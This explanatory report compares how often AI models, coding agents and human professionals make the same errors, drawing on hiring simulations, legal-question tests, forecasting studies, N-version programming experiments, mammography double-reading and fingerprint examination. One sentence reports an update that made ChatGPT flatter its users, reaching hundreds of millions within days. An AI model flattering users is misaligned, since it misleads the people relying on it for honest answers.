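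The researchers, two of whom had developed the theory that applicants can gain from a shared algorithm, then simulated a market in which each firm had one job to fill. As the theory predicts, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all firms used one model. Using one model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. Someone who applied to 30 firms was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one, compared with seven times as likely when firms ranked applicants at random.

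Among the arrangements with AI, employers did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model. They did best with the latest models from different companies, even though these agreed with each other more than randomly selected models did. The latest models' greater accuracy more than made up for their lower diversity. This result depends on the researchers' own ratings of 450 CV-job pairs, which are partly subjective.

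### When a vote loses to the best model

A vote among several models should correct errors that only a few of them make. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 15 models and 305 four-option questions. The vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. Among the models that got a question wrong, an average of 87% chose the same wrong option.

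The vote did better than most of the individual models, however. The 15 models were right about 75% of the time on average, so voting gained nine or ten percentage points over picking one at random. If their errors had been independent, a majority would have been right about 98% of the time. Shared errors therefore removed much of the potential benefit of voting. The weaker models' votes also counted as much as the stronger models' votes, so the weaker models could outvote the stronger ones wherever they shared a mistake.

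Manrique and colleagues also report that on 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, and they conclude that the models collectively know the answer. This is much weaker evidence than it seems, because 15 people guessing at random among four options would produce at least one right answer on 98.7% of questions.

Fortuna and Bertalanič found a similar result with estimates. A mixed team of five similarly accurate models had a 6.6% smaller error than teams of copies of each. But none of the 4,928 mixtures they tried was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. Among five-model teams, the members' average accuracy predicted the team's error almost perfectly, while the correlation between their errors predicted very little.

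An organisation that knows which model is best for its work may therefore gain nothing by adding weaker ones. If it doesn't know, having several models vote is more useful, because this avoids the risk of picking one of the worst.

### Agreement that comes from the test

Two models can be marked wrong for the same answer without sharing a fault. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will appear to make the same mistake. As models improve, errors in the key account for a larger share of their apparent mistakes.

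Suppose a test has 100 four-option questions and the key is wrong on three. Two models err independently, and when they are wrong they choose evenly among the wrong options. If the key were right, they would agree on a third of their shared errors. With the faulty key, the results look like this:

| True accuracy of both models | Questions on which both are marked wrong | Share of these with the same answer |
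|---|---|---|
| 60% | 18 | 36% |
| 95% | 3 | 89% |

A few mistakes in the answer key can therefore make it look as if better models make more similar errors. Such mistakes can't explain everything that Kim and colleagues found, because weaker models also agreed well above chance. An audit of Fortuna and Bertalanič's answer key flagged 5.5% of questions as possibly wrong, and removing those questions made little difference. But the models they tested were often wrong by a factor of 100 or more, so mistakes in the key accounted for few of their errors. An audit matters much more for a model that gets 95% of questions right, because mistakes in the key could account for a large share of its apparent errors.

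Questions can mislead models in other ways. Manrique and colleagues looked at the ten questions that the fewest models got right. Two referred to a document that the models hadn't received, and a lawyer without it would probably have failed them too. One depended on a recent court ruling, and one contained an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Others were ambiguous or concerned a disputed point of law.

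Random choice is also too low a baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Test writers often base wrong options on common mistakes, such as forgetting to carry a digit, so people working independently tend to choose the same ones.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a better baseline. They had 38 models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6, answer questions from ten benchmarks, five times per question. For every pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how tempting each wrong option was. Agreement still exceeded this baseline, by an average of about 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum.

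That figure is hard to interpret because of two problems with the baseline. If all 38 models choose a wrong option that no person would choose, the baseline discounts their agreement as if the option were generally appealing. It also uses each model's overall error rate, so it doesn't discount the agreement that arises because some questions are harder than others, which would make even unrelated models fail together.

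Tieman and Markou also tried to find models with different errors by using a file-compression program, which saves space by spotting repeated patterns. If two models' texts take up much less space when compressed together than separately, they share patterns. The researchers compared this saving with the saving on scrambled versions of the same texts, to remove similarities that come only from using the same characters. Excess agreement was 0.167 for the pairs whose writing was most alike and 0.086 for the least alike. It barely varied with differences in the texts' meaning (0.141 against 0.139). The association is modest, but it suggests that an organisation could choose a second model partly by comparing samples of text, without an answer key.

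### Forecasts with the same errors

Forecasts of real events avoid the problem of tempting options, but measuring their errors raises another problem. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" on each of 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. He calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The errors had an average correlation of 0.77 between models. Some of the events had happened before the models' training ended, but the correlation was about the same after he removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen.

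Spiro concludes that the three models behave like a single oracle with some noise. The correlation between their errors doesn't justify so strong a claim, because each error is calculated from the same outcome. Suppose two people forecast a long series of coin tosses, and each randomly gives a 40% or 60% chance of heads every time. Their forecasts are unrelated, but by this measure their errors have a correlation of 0.96, because both forecasts are too low whenever the coin lands heads and too high whenever it lands tails. Spiro quotes lower correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but these are comparable only if the earlier research measured errors in the same way.

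All three models overestimated the probability of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is a better sign of shared error. Averaging their forecasts would not remove that bias.

### Why models might share errors

Some models make the same mistakes because one was developed from the other. Kim and colleagues found that a Meta model that can process images and an earlier text-only model from the same family chose the same wrong option on 97% of the questions they both got wrong. Spiro suggests three other reasons why models from competing companies make the same mistakes: they learn from much of the same public text, their developers train them on similar human feedback, and they have similar architectures.

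The evidence doesn't yet separate these causes. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more steeply with accuracy in models trained to follow instructions, which fits the second explanation. Their early analysis also suggests that changing the architecture may not make models differ much. Fortuna and Bertalanič couldn't detect any extra similarity between models of the same family.

Manrique and colleagues report that the strongest models gave similar answers regardless of which company made them, and interpret this as a sign of shared competence. But they counted all matching answers, including correct ones, and accurate models agree on most questions anyway, so the similarity is little evidence of whether the models make the same mistakes.

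Models may get some of their shared errors from people. All 15 of Fortuna and Bertalanič's models tended to overestimate quantities below around two million and underestimate larger ones. People's estimates also lean towards the middle of a range. In the models, this tendency explained only about 17% of the variation in errors between questions, and their errors remained strongly correlated without it. Spiro found a correlation of 0.87 between the models' biases across five subjects and the biases of human forecasters before ChatGPT's release. This is consistent with models learning human biases from text, but five subjects are too few to establish it.

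If models learn their mistakes from human writing, people who learned from the same writing may make the same mistakes. None of these studies measured how often people made the same errors as each other on its questions. So high agreement between models shows that a second model is a weaker check than it looks, but not that it is a weaker check than a second person. One of the few direct comparisons comes from programming, where 27 students and 48 coding agents wrote the same program.

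## One program written by 27 students and by 48 coding agents

Engineers often protect critical systems by duplicating parts, so that a machine with three pumps keeps running if one breaks. This doesn't help with design faults in software, because every copy of a program fails on the same inputs. In the late 1970s, computer scientists proposed multi-version programming, in which several programmers each write the program from the same specification without consulting each other. The system then runs all the versions on every input and uses the output that most of them produce.

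The remedy depends on the versions failing independently. Suppose three programs each fail on one input in 1,000. If their failures are independent, at least two of them will fail together on only about three inputs in a million. If they all fail on the same inputs, the majority will be wrong on one input in 1,000, the same rate as a single program.

Airbus has used separately written programs in several of its aircraft. Boeing decided against them for its 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and systems engineers, and that communication helps catch mistakes in the requirements (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001, *Modelling software design diversity*).

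### The student experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a fictional missile-defence system. The program receives up to 100 points from a radar and checks 15 conditions, such as whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. It then decides whether to launch an interceptor.

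The students could use reference books but could not discuss the work with each other. They received 15 worked examples, and their programs had to pass 200 random tests. Each program had a different set of tests, so that a shared set wouldn't filter out the same fault from every program.

The researchers then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared its 241 results per input with those of a reference program. A single wrong result counted as a failure. Six programs never failed, 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and even the worst was right on 99%. Students tended to underestimate their program's reliability, with a median estimate of 95% among the 21 who gave one.

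But 1,255 inputs caused at least two programs to fail, and two inputs caused eight to fail. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been about 127 such joint failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Knight and Leveson measured the gap with a z-statistic, the number of standard deviations between the observed and expected counts. It was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at their chosen 99% confidence level.

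The shared faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all involved programs from both universities, so having the same teachers doesn't explain the result. For example, one Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program also failed on all of them.

### The dispute over the result

The experiment angered supporters of multi-version programming, above all Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped develop the method. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson quote the objections of Avizienis and his former students and answer each one.

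The critics blamed a "casual programming process" and thought a more disciplined one would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their students' programs failed less often than any program for which the UCLA group had published failure rates. They also pointed out that a participant with more than ten years of professional experience wrote a program that shared failures with one written by a student with no professional experience.

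Critics also complained that the task was too small to allow much variety. Its specification was six pages long, compared with 64 in a later UCLA experiment. Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA specification was long because it prescribed which algorithms to use, which leaves less room for variety. Both programs were tiny by industrial standards.

The critics also considered 200 tests far too few for software that lives depend on. Knight and Leveson agreed, but the tests were only meant to screen out unsuitable programs, and more testing would have removed the faults the experiment was designed to study. They cited other work in which even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that make programs fail together.

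Finally, the UCLA group had not reported how often programs were wrong on the same input, which is what makes a vote fail. It had found only one identical pair among 82 faults and took this as evidence that shared faults are rare. But *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) found that some students had made equivalent mistakes, while others had made apparently different mistakes that still caused failures on the same unusual inputs.

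The best answer to the critics was a NASA-led study that produced 20 programs through a process much like the one the critics recommended. One of the critics took part. According to Knight and Leveson, the study also found that the programs did not fail independently.

Another objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that some of the "failures" may not have been mistakes. ORA, a firm that checked programs mathematically, argued this in *Verifying Launch Interceptor Routines With the Asymptotic Method* (1994). Because of rounding, two valid methods can give different answers when a point lies almost exactly on a boundary. If several students used a valid method that the reference program didn't, their programs would seem to fail together. For instance, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. Knight and Leveson counted this as a fault, but ORA saw no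 clear reason to think it less accurate.

Rounding can't explain all the shared failures, though. More than one student made the clear mistake of forgetting that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero.

### The same task for coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents that write software. They used five tools, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor, with 23 models from several companies. Each combination of tool and model had to write the program from the original specification, once each in Python, Rust and Pascal.

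Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 screening tests. Twelve of the others produced no usable program, five crashed and four gave wrong results. Those 48 programs then ran on a million inputs, and 27 never failed, including all 11 written with Codex. The worst failed 10,469 times. At least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with 115 expected if they had failed independently (z = 29.20).

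It is tempting to conclude that the agents' failures were less correlated than the students', whose z was 100.51. But z measures how strongly the data contradict independence, and this also depends on how many programs there are, how often each one fails and how many inputs the researchers try. Ron and colleagues' own results for each programming language show how misleading a ranking by z would be:

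| Agent programs | Number | Joint failures expected | Joint failures observed | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 48 | 115.36 | 429 | 29.2 |
| Python | 18 | 23.97 | 419 | 80.7 |
| Rust | 17 | 4.91 | 419 | 186.9 |
| Pascal | 13 | 2.70 | 419 | 253.3 |

All three languages have the same number of joint failures, but z is three times as high for Pascal as for Python because fewer joint failures were expected for Pascal. Another weakness of counting joint failures is that an input on which two programs fail gets the same weight as one on which 18 fail, although the difference is crucial for a vote.

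### What a vote of three achieves

A fairer comparison is how often the majority of three programs is wrong. Ron and colleagues calculated this for all 17,296 possible groups of three agent programs. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, had done the same for the students. The table gives average failures per million inputs:

| | Students | Coding agents |
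|---|---|---|
| One program | 698 | 387 |
| Vote of three | 37 | 131 |
| Vote of three if failures were independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |

The last row is calculated from the expected joint failures. The 48 agent programs form 1,128 pairs, so 115 expected joint failures is about 0.1 per pair. A group of three contains three pairs, and its vote fails when both programs in any pair fail together, so the expected number of failed votes is about 0.3 per group. The same calculation for the 351 pairs of student programs gives about one.

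Voting removed two thirds of the agents' failures, and more than two thirds of the groups of three never failed. But the average group still failed over 400 times as often as it would have if its programs had failed independently. For the students, the figure was about 34 times. So although a typical agent program was better than a typical student program, three agent programs voting together did worse than three student programs.

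This is because so many agent programs failed on the same inputs. The published counts are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs sharing the same 419 failures. Three programs picked at random would then include at least two of those 18 about 31.3% of the time, and 31.3% of 419 is 131, the observed average. When student programs failed together, on average only three of the 27 were wrong, so the other two programs in a group of three could usually outvote a faulty one.

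Roughly four fifths of the agents' gain also came from outvoting their worst program, which failed on about 10,000 inputs that the others handled correctly. The students' gain depended less on one bad program. When Littlewood and colleagues left out the students' worst program, voting still cut average failures from 354 to 32.

Buying from different suppliers would have given little protection. Ron and colleagues compared all pairs of programs in which both had failed at least once. Of the 158 pairs of agent programs written with different tools, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. None of the 90 student pairs with one program from each university did. Some of this difference arises because the agents made fewer other mistakes. The students' failing programs had about two faults each, and a program with its own fault as well as a shared one can't fail on exactly the same inputs as another.

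This is the closest thing to a like-for-like test of whether AI systems share more errors than people do, and it suggests that they do. But it concerns one program, and nearly all of the agents' joint failures come from one mistake. On a task where no single mistake was so easy to make, the agents might have shared almost no failures. Voting has also helped some human-written programs just as little. Littlewood and colleagues report that in the NASA study, which tested 20 programs under six simulated conditions, a vote of three reduced failures by a factor of between two and 64. In four of the six conditions the factor was below five, not far from the factor of three for the agents' programs.

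Unlike the students, agents whose programs failed the screening had no chance to fix them, as Shape of Code points out. It adds that error rates in later studies of human programmers were much lower than the students', so the agents' lower average may be weak evidence of how they compare with professionals. The agents may also have had an advantage, because the specification has been public since the 1980s and solutions to it could have been in the models' training data.

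### The parts that people and agents got wrong

The agents' main mistake was in two conditions that test whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points. When the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them. For example, a circle with a radius of 5 contains the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), but the circle that passes through all three has a radius of 13. If the limit is 8, a program with this fault will wrongly report that the points don't fit.

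People have made this mistake too. ORA found it in a program that students at Syracuse University wrote from the same specification. It isn't clear whether any of the 27 students in the original experiment made it, because Knight and Leveson's paper describes only four of the 45 faults they found.

Both groups had trouble with two conditions in the specification that compare an angle with a limit. Four of the students used cosines there. Programs written with Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on them because they measured the angle in the opposite direction. The direction makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but with rounding it can change the answer in borderline cases. ORA's objection also applies here, and some of these disagreements may not be real mistakes.

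Ron and colleagues attribute many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Ambiguity could reasonably explain the errors with angles, since the specification doesn't make clear which way to measure them. It doesn't explain the errors with circles, because the specification is clear that the test is whether the points fit within or on a circle, not whether the circle passes through them. Rewriting unclear passages would therefore not fix the agents' most common mistake.

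Some parts of the task were probably difficult for anyone. When Knight and Leveson asked their students which parts gave them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. But difficulty alone doesn't explain why so many agents chose the same wrong circle. The agents may have learned the same shortcut from similar training data, but the experiment didn't test this.

Random testing is a poor way to find such a mistake. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has about a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests. A tester would need more than 7,000 random tests for a 95% chance of exposing the fault. A tester who knew about the mistake could expose it with one flat triangle, then check every other agent's program the same way.

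## How far human professionals make the same mistakes

An organisation that doesn't trust one model to check another can have one person check another's work instead, but the two may have the same blind spots. The 27 student programmers failed together about ten times as often as they would have by chance, even though they weren't allowed to discuss the task. Professionals often have more in common than those students did, because they read the same books, follow the same rules and talk to each other.

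### Why colleagues share errors

Two pharmacists might both approve a dose that is too high for a patient with weak kidneys. Their textbook may have given the wrong limit, or they may both have followed a national guideline that is right for most patients but not for this one. The laboratory may have mixed up two blood samples, making the patient's kidneys appear healthy. Or one pharmacist may have checked less carefully after seeing that the other had already signed the form.

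Each cause needs a different remedy. A pharmacist who trained in another country might know the right limit, but the wrong blood result would mislead her too. Hiding the signature would make the second check independent of the first, but it wouldn't correct the textbook.

Guidelines also reduce the noise that Kahneman objected to, because professionals who follow the same rule reach the same answer. But where the rule is wrong, a second opinion from someone who follows it will be wrong too.

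### Cancers that two radiologists miss

Breast screening provides some of the best data on shared errors, because many programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, and many of the cancers they miss are diagnosed later. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) covers 487,118 women screened in Norway between 2006 and 2017. Two radiologists independently scored each mammogram from 1 (normal) to 5 (highly suspicious). If either gave a score of 2 or more, they discussed whether to call the woman back.

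Screening found 3,024 cancers. In 697 of these cases (23%), one of the two radiologists had scored the mammogram as normal. Doctors diagnosed another 911 cancers in the two years after screening, and both radiologists had scored the mammogram as normal in 735 of them.

Both radiologists therefore gave a normal score to about 19% of all the cancers, but many of these tumours were too small to see or had not yet formed. Martiniussen and colleagues cite research in which 20% to 25% of such cancers were visible on the earlier mammogram to radiologists who knew what to look for. At that rate, both radiologists would have missed about 150 to 180 visible cancers.

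Among cancers found by screening, when one radiologist spotted a cancer, the other missed it about 13% of the time. If their errors had been independent, they would also have missed 13% of the cancers that their colleague missed, and both would have missed only about 50. They seem to have shared roughly three times that many misses. This estimate is rough, because tumours look more obvious in hindsight and the share of them that was visible comes from other research.

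A smaller study of 28,636 women, *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*, supports the same conclusion. One reader missed 12.2% of cancers, and two readers together missed 5.2%. If their errors had been independent, two readers would have missed about 1.5%.

Small tumours probably explain part of the overlap. In Norway, the cancers that both radiologists flagged had a median diameter of 14 millimetres, compared with 11 for those only one flagged. A tumour that is hard for one radiologist to see is likely to be hard for the other, wherever they trained.

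Other misses are individual slips. *Discordant and false-negative interpretations at digital breast tomosynthesis* reports that about 30% of the cancers found by screening in an Oslo trial were caught by only one of the two readers. Reviewers later judged that almost all of these cancers showed clearly enough on the three-dimensional scans to act on. In one group of these cancers, nearly half of the readers who missed the cancer had spent less time on the scan than readers typically spend on a normal one. A colleague who reads the same scan at another time has a good chance of catching a mistake made in haste.

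### Fingerprint examiners

Fingerprint examiners compare a mark from a crime scene with a clean print from a known person. They can declare a match, exclude the person, or call the comparison inconclusive. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012), 72 examiners each rejudged 25 pairs of prints they had first judged about seven months earlier. Nobody told them they had seen the pairs before.

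In the original test, these examiners had wrongly excluded the right person in 8.8% of the comparisons where the prints matched. When they saw the same pairs again, they repeated 30% of these errors. Ulery and colleagues estimate that a different examiner would have made the same error in 19% of these cases.

Out of 1,000 true matches, the first examiner would wrongly exclude 88, and a second examiner who didn't know the first result would wrongly exclude 17 of those 88. If the examiners' errors were independent, the second would repeat only 8.8% of the first's errors, or about eight. On the κ scale from the first section, the error correlation is roughly 0.1 between two examiners and roughly 0.2 between one examiner's two attempts.

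Most of the errors therefore didn't recur even when the same person looked again. The language models in Fortuna and Bertalanič's study seem very different, because they mostly repeated their errors from run to run. But that study measured how far off each estimate was, so we can't rank the two results.

The examiners also usually didn't reach the right answer on a second look. Of the 226 wrong exclusions they saw again, they changed only 47 to a match. They called most of the others inconclusive or decided that the mark was too poor to use. A laboratory that compared the two decisions would know that the result was doubtful, but often still not know whose print it was.

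Examiners also rated how difficult each comparison was, and these ratings predicted disagreement well. Other examiners reached the same conclusion in 85% of the matches that the first examiner rated easy or moderate, and in 55% of those rated difficult. But examiners were no more likely to repeat a wrong exclusion if they had rated the pair difficult. A laboratory that sent only difficult pairs to a second examiner could therefore miss many of the errors that examiners share.

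Two other studies of forensic examiners also found the same mistakes repeated more often than would be expected by chance. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025) tested 156 fingerprint examiners on pairs of prints found by searching the FBI's current database. The National Institute of Justice describes the other, a study of analysts who use bloodstains to work out how blood was shed.

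| Type of error | Share of judgments that were wrong | Share of these errors that a second person repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly excluding a true match (2012) | 8.8% | 19% |
| Wrongly excluding a true match (2025) | 4.2% | 15% |
| Wrong conclusion about a bloodstain | 11% | 18–34% |

If the errors were independent, the last column would be no higher than the one before it. Even so, in each of the three studies, the second person repeated fewer than half of the errors.

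The most dangerous fingerprint error is declaring a match between prints from two different people, because it can send an innocent person to prison. Examiners made this error only six times in the original test that Ulery and colleagues followed up, each time on a different pair of prints. When examiners saw four of these pairs again, they didn't repeat the error. In the 2025 study, too, no examiner repeated another examiner's false match.

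### When the checker knows the first opinion

After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, an FBI examiner wrongly matched a fingerprint from the investigation to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, and two other examiners confirmed the match. Spanish police then identified the fingerprint as another man's. The FBI withdrew its match and apologised to Mayfield, who had spent 14 days in custody, according to the US Department of Justice's Office of the Inspector General.

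The two confirming examiners knew what the first examiner had concluded. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, an international panel described their work as "tainted" by this knowledge and recommended that people who don't know the earlier result do some of the checks.

The contrast with the tests suggests, but doesn't prove, that knowing a colleague's opinion can lead others to repeat that colleague's mistake. A search through millions of fingerprints can turn up a stranger's print that looks very similar, and this could have misled three examiners even if they had worked separately. Still, blind checking removes one cause of shared error and takes little extra time or money.

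Not all second opinions in medicine are blind either. Martiniussen and colleagues note that European guidelines recommend having two radiologists read each mammogram, but don't specify whether they should do so independently. A low rate of disagreement is therefore hard to interpret. *Audit of screening-detected breast cancers with discordant interpretations on double-read screening mammography* (Batohi, Rahim and colleagues, 2013) found that the two readers at King's College Hospital in London disagreed on 8.5% of cancers, compared with 23% in Norway. The London readers may have been better at spotting cancer, or they may have influenced each other.

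### Economic forecasters

Economic forecasters' errors overlap much more. *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (Diebold, Mora and Shin, 2025) analysed a quarterly survey of professional forecasters in the United States from 1968 to 2023. The average correlation between two forecasters' errors was 0.80 to 0.84 for economic growth and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation, depending on how far ahead they forecast.

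These correlations determine how much an organisation gains by averaging several forecasts. If ρ is the correlation and k is the number of forecasters, the mean squared error of their average, as a share of one forecaster's, is:

remaining error = ρ + (1 − ρ) / k

Averaging reduces only the second term, the part of the error that differs between forecasters. For the shortest forecasts, the results are:

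| | Correlation | Error left with 5 forecasters | Error left with 15 forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 0.80 | 84% | 82% |
| Inflation | 0.58 | 66% | 61% |
| Independent errors | 0 | 20% | 7% |

Asking 15 economists about growth is therefore barely better than asking five, and five aren't much better than one.

Diebold and colleagues attribute the overlap to forecasters having much the same information. But events that nobody could have foreseen can also inflate these correlations, as they can Spiro's correlation between AI models, because they make everyone wrong in the same direction. The data include 2020, when the pandemic caused a sudden collapse in output, and squaring the errors gives such quarters a lot of weight. Although the correlations show how little a second economist adds, we can't tell from them how often economists make the same avoidable mistake.

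They also cast doubt on Spiro's range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Spiro cited a 2014 paper by Albert Mannes and colleagues for this range rather than measuring it. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, a 2012 draft by Mannes, Soll and Larrick on the same subject, reports how much averaging helped, not how strongly errors were correlated. The average of a group's estimates was 37% closer to the truth than a typical member's in laboratory experiments, and 21% closer among professional economists.

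If errors follow a bell curve, averaging a large group should reduce the typical error by about 45% when the correlation between people's errors is 0.3, and by about 68% when it is 0.1. Mannes and colleagues found smaller gains, which suggests higher correlations, although the gains would also be smaller if most people erred in the same direction on every question. Either way, it isn't safe to assume a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for professionals.

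This doesn't mean economists share errors as much as AI models do. The economists forecast quantities every quarter, while the models gave probabilities for yes-or-no questions on many subjects. A fair comparison would give economists and models the same questions and information on the same day.

People outside a profession sometimes avoid its shared errors. *Metawisdom of the Crowd* (2023) reports that American households expected the 2021–2022 surge in inflation while central bankers and other experts played down the possibility. In this case, a survey of households would probably have been a better check on an expert's forecast than a second expert, though one episode doesn't show that households are better forecasters in general.

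### The belief that fingerprint matching made no errors

Professionals can also be wrong about how reliable their field is. According to *Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints*, people in the fingerprint field sometimes claimed that identification was "infallible" or had a "zero error rate" if an experienced examiner applied the method properly. Courts had long accepted fingerprint evidence, but few researchers had tested its accuracy.

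The claim that the method was perfect was very hard to disprove because it applied only when the examiner used the method properly. If a match turned out to be false, the method's defenders could blame the examiner. More second opinions wouldn't have helped, because an examiner who confirmed a colleague's match would have seemed to confirm the method too.

Several things undermined the belief. Mistakes in prominent cases became public, and an FBI committee recommended measuring how often examiners were wrong. In 2009, the US National Academy of Sciences drew attention to how little research there was. In 2011, the FBI and the research organisation Noblis published a test of examiners that used prints whose sources were known. According to the Office of Justice Programs, examiners falsely matched 0.1% of the pairs of prints from different people and wrongly excluded 7.5% of the pairs from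 the same person.

The measured rate of false matches was low, so the profession was right that a match is strong evidence but wrong to claim certainty. The results were published five years after the committee's recommendation. They required comparisons with known answers, because asking examiners for their opinion could not have produced them.

### What makes people's errors differ

Professionals with the same training still apply it differently. Fingerprint examiners have no numerical standard for how much similarity is enough for a match. Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues (2020) found that examiners disagree partly because they have different implicit thresholds for reaching a conclusion. One may exclude a person where another would call the same prints inconclusive. This noise is unfair to suspects whose case depends on who examines the print, but it also gives a second examiner a chance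 to catch the first one's mistake.

Some errors come mainly from a few individuals. In the 2025 fingerprint study, one examiner made most of the false matches. In *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, 173 examiners compared bullets and cartridge cases, and a small number of them made most of the errors. About 80% made no errors with bullets, but many would have had a perfect record by luck, because each examiner made only about 50 comparisons in total and error rates were low. An employer can retrain or reassign an examiner who makes unusually many errors. Until then, a randomly chosen colleague would probably judge the same prints more accurately.

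Experience can also make people good at different things. *All Forecasters Are Not the Same* (Rich and Tracy, 2021) found that some professional forecasters did relatively well in calm periods and others in volatile ones. An organisation that keeps only those with the best recent record might lose the people it needs when conditions change.

Following different schools of thought may reduce the overlap in professionals' errors more than working in different places does. Diebold and colleagues point out that simple models of recent growth are hard to beat, whereas economists use a wider range of models for inflation. This may be why economists' errors overlap less for inflation. By contrast, attending different universities did little to reduce the overlap in the student programmers' faults.

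Turnover seems to do little to prevent shared errors. Forecasters stayed in the survey for less than four years on average, so the panel changed many times between 1968 and 2023, yet the correlations over the whole period are high. New economists have different professional backgrounds but see the same official statistics as everyone else.

Rivalry gives people a reason to look for each other's mistakes. A defence lawyer who finds a flaw in the prosecution's fingerprint evidence may win the case, and a researcher can build a reputation by overturning an accepted result. People who had no part in the original decision may also be more willing to question it. The Spanish police had not made the match to Mayfield, so they had no conclusion of their own to defend. But rivals who accept the same textbook may compete fiercely without questioning it.

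### A wrong textbook and a model with millions of users

The harm from a shared error also depends on how many cases it affects. In the Norwegian screening programme, 196 radiologists read mammograms during the study, and a typical one read about 3,000 a year. One radiologist's blind spot would affect only about 3,000 women a year, and another radiologist would also read each of their mammograms.

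A textbook error could affect all 196 radiologists, but probably not equally. Suppose 60% of them had learned from a book that describes a rare tumour as harmless, and half of those had since learned from experience that this was wrong. Then 30% would still think the tumour was harmless. If the programme paired radiologists at random, both would make the mistake in about 9% of cases of this tumour. If a single model had learned the same mistake and read every mammogram, it would classify nearly all of these tumours as harmless, and a second copy would make the same errors.

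If every radiologist still believed the textbook, two radiologists would be no better than two copies of the same model. They could even be worse, because replacing the book and persuading everyone who learned from it may take years. A company can correct a model much faster once someone notices the error, but people who learned the same error are unlikely to notice it.

Models can also spread an error faster and more widely than textbooks do. A new edition reaches a profession gradually, as students graduate and libraries replace old copies, and it usually stays within one field. An OpenAI update that made ChatGPT flatter users reached hundreds of millions of people within about two days, and they used ChatGPT for questions in many fields, including medicine and law. An error in a model's risk assessments could therefore affect a doctor and an accountant in the same week.

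Professionals who consult the same model may also start to make its mistakes, so the two kinds of sharing could merge. Spiro looked for this effect in 179 forecasting questions on Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The forecasts moved towards what AI models would later predict, but they also moved towards the actual outcomes. After accounting for that, Spiro detected no further movement towards the models' predictions.

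That result is only mildly reassuring. The study had about a 23% chance of detecting an influence as large as the one it estimated, and Metaculus forecasters were collectively much more accurate than the models, so the forecasters had little reason to copy them. The online raters in Shi and colleagues' study were slightly less accurate than the model, and they made errors more like the model's when they could see its suggestions. If radiologists or lawyers react the same way, a human second opinion will become less independent as more of them use the same model.

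## What error patterns do to the error rate that high-stakes work requires

The accuracy an AI needs before it can safely replace a person depends on how many of its errors get past the people checking its work and how many happen at once. The effect of each factor can be calculated. The examples of prescriptions, permits and gas leaks use illustrative round numbers, so they show how much each factor matters, not how accurate any real system needs to be.

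### Errors that reviewers miss

The simplest case is a reviewer who looks at everything and corrects whatever errors she notices:

residual error rate = error rate × share of errors missed

Suppose a pharmacy's staff make mistakes on 1% of prescriptions and reviewers miss 10% of these mistakes. Then 0.1% of prescriptions go out wrong. If the reviewers miss 50% of an AI's mistakes, the AI can make mistakes on only 0.2% of prescriptions, because half of 0.2% is also 0.1%. In general:

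required AI error rate = human error rate × share of human errors missed / share of AI errors missed

If reviewers miss AI errors as often as staff errors, the AI only has to match the staff's error rate. In the best available experiment, physicians given wrong advice did about equally badly whether the advice was labeled as coming from an AI or a colleague, so a fivefold difference in miss rates is far from established.

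Reviewers often have time to look at only some of the work, and then errors also get through because nobody looks:

share missed = 1 − (share of errors in the rechecked cases × share of those errors noticed)

Suppose reviewers recheck a fifth of the prescriptions and notice 90% of the errors in them, whether staff or an AI made them. The staff know their own limits well enough that 80% of their errors are in that fifth, but only 40% of the AI's errors are in the fifth chosen using its confidence scores. The reviewers then miss 28% of the staff's errors and 64% of the AI's. To leave no more errors after review than staff with a 1% error rate, the AI would need an error rate of about 0.44%.

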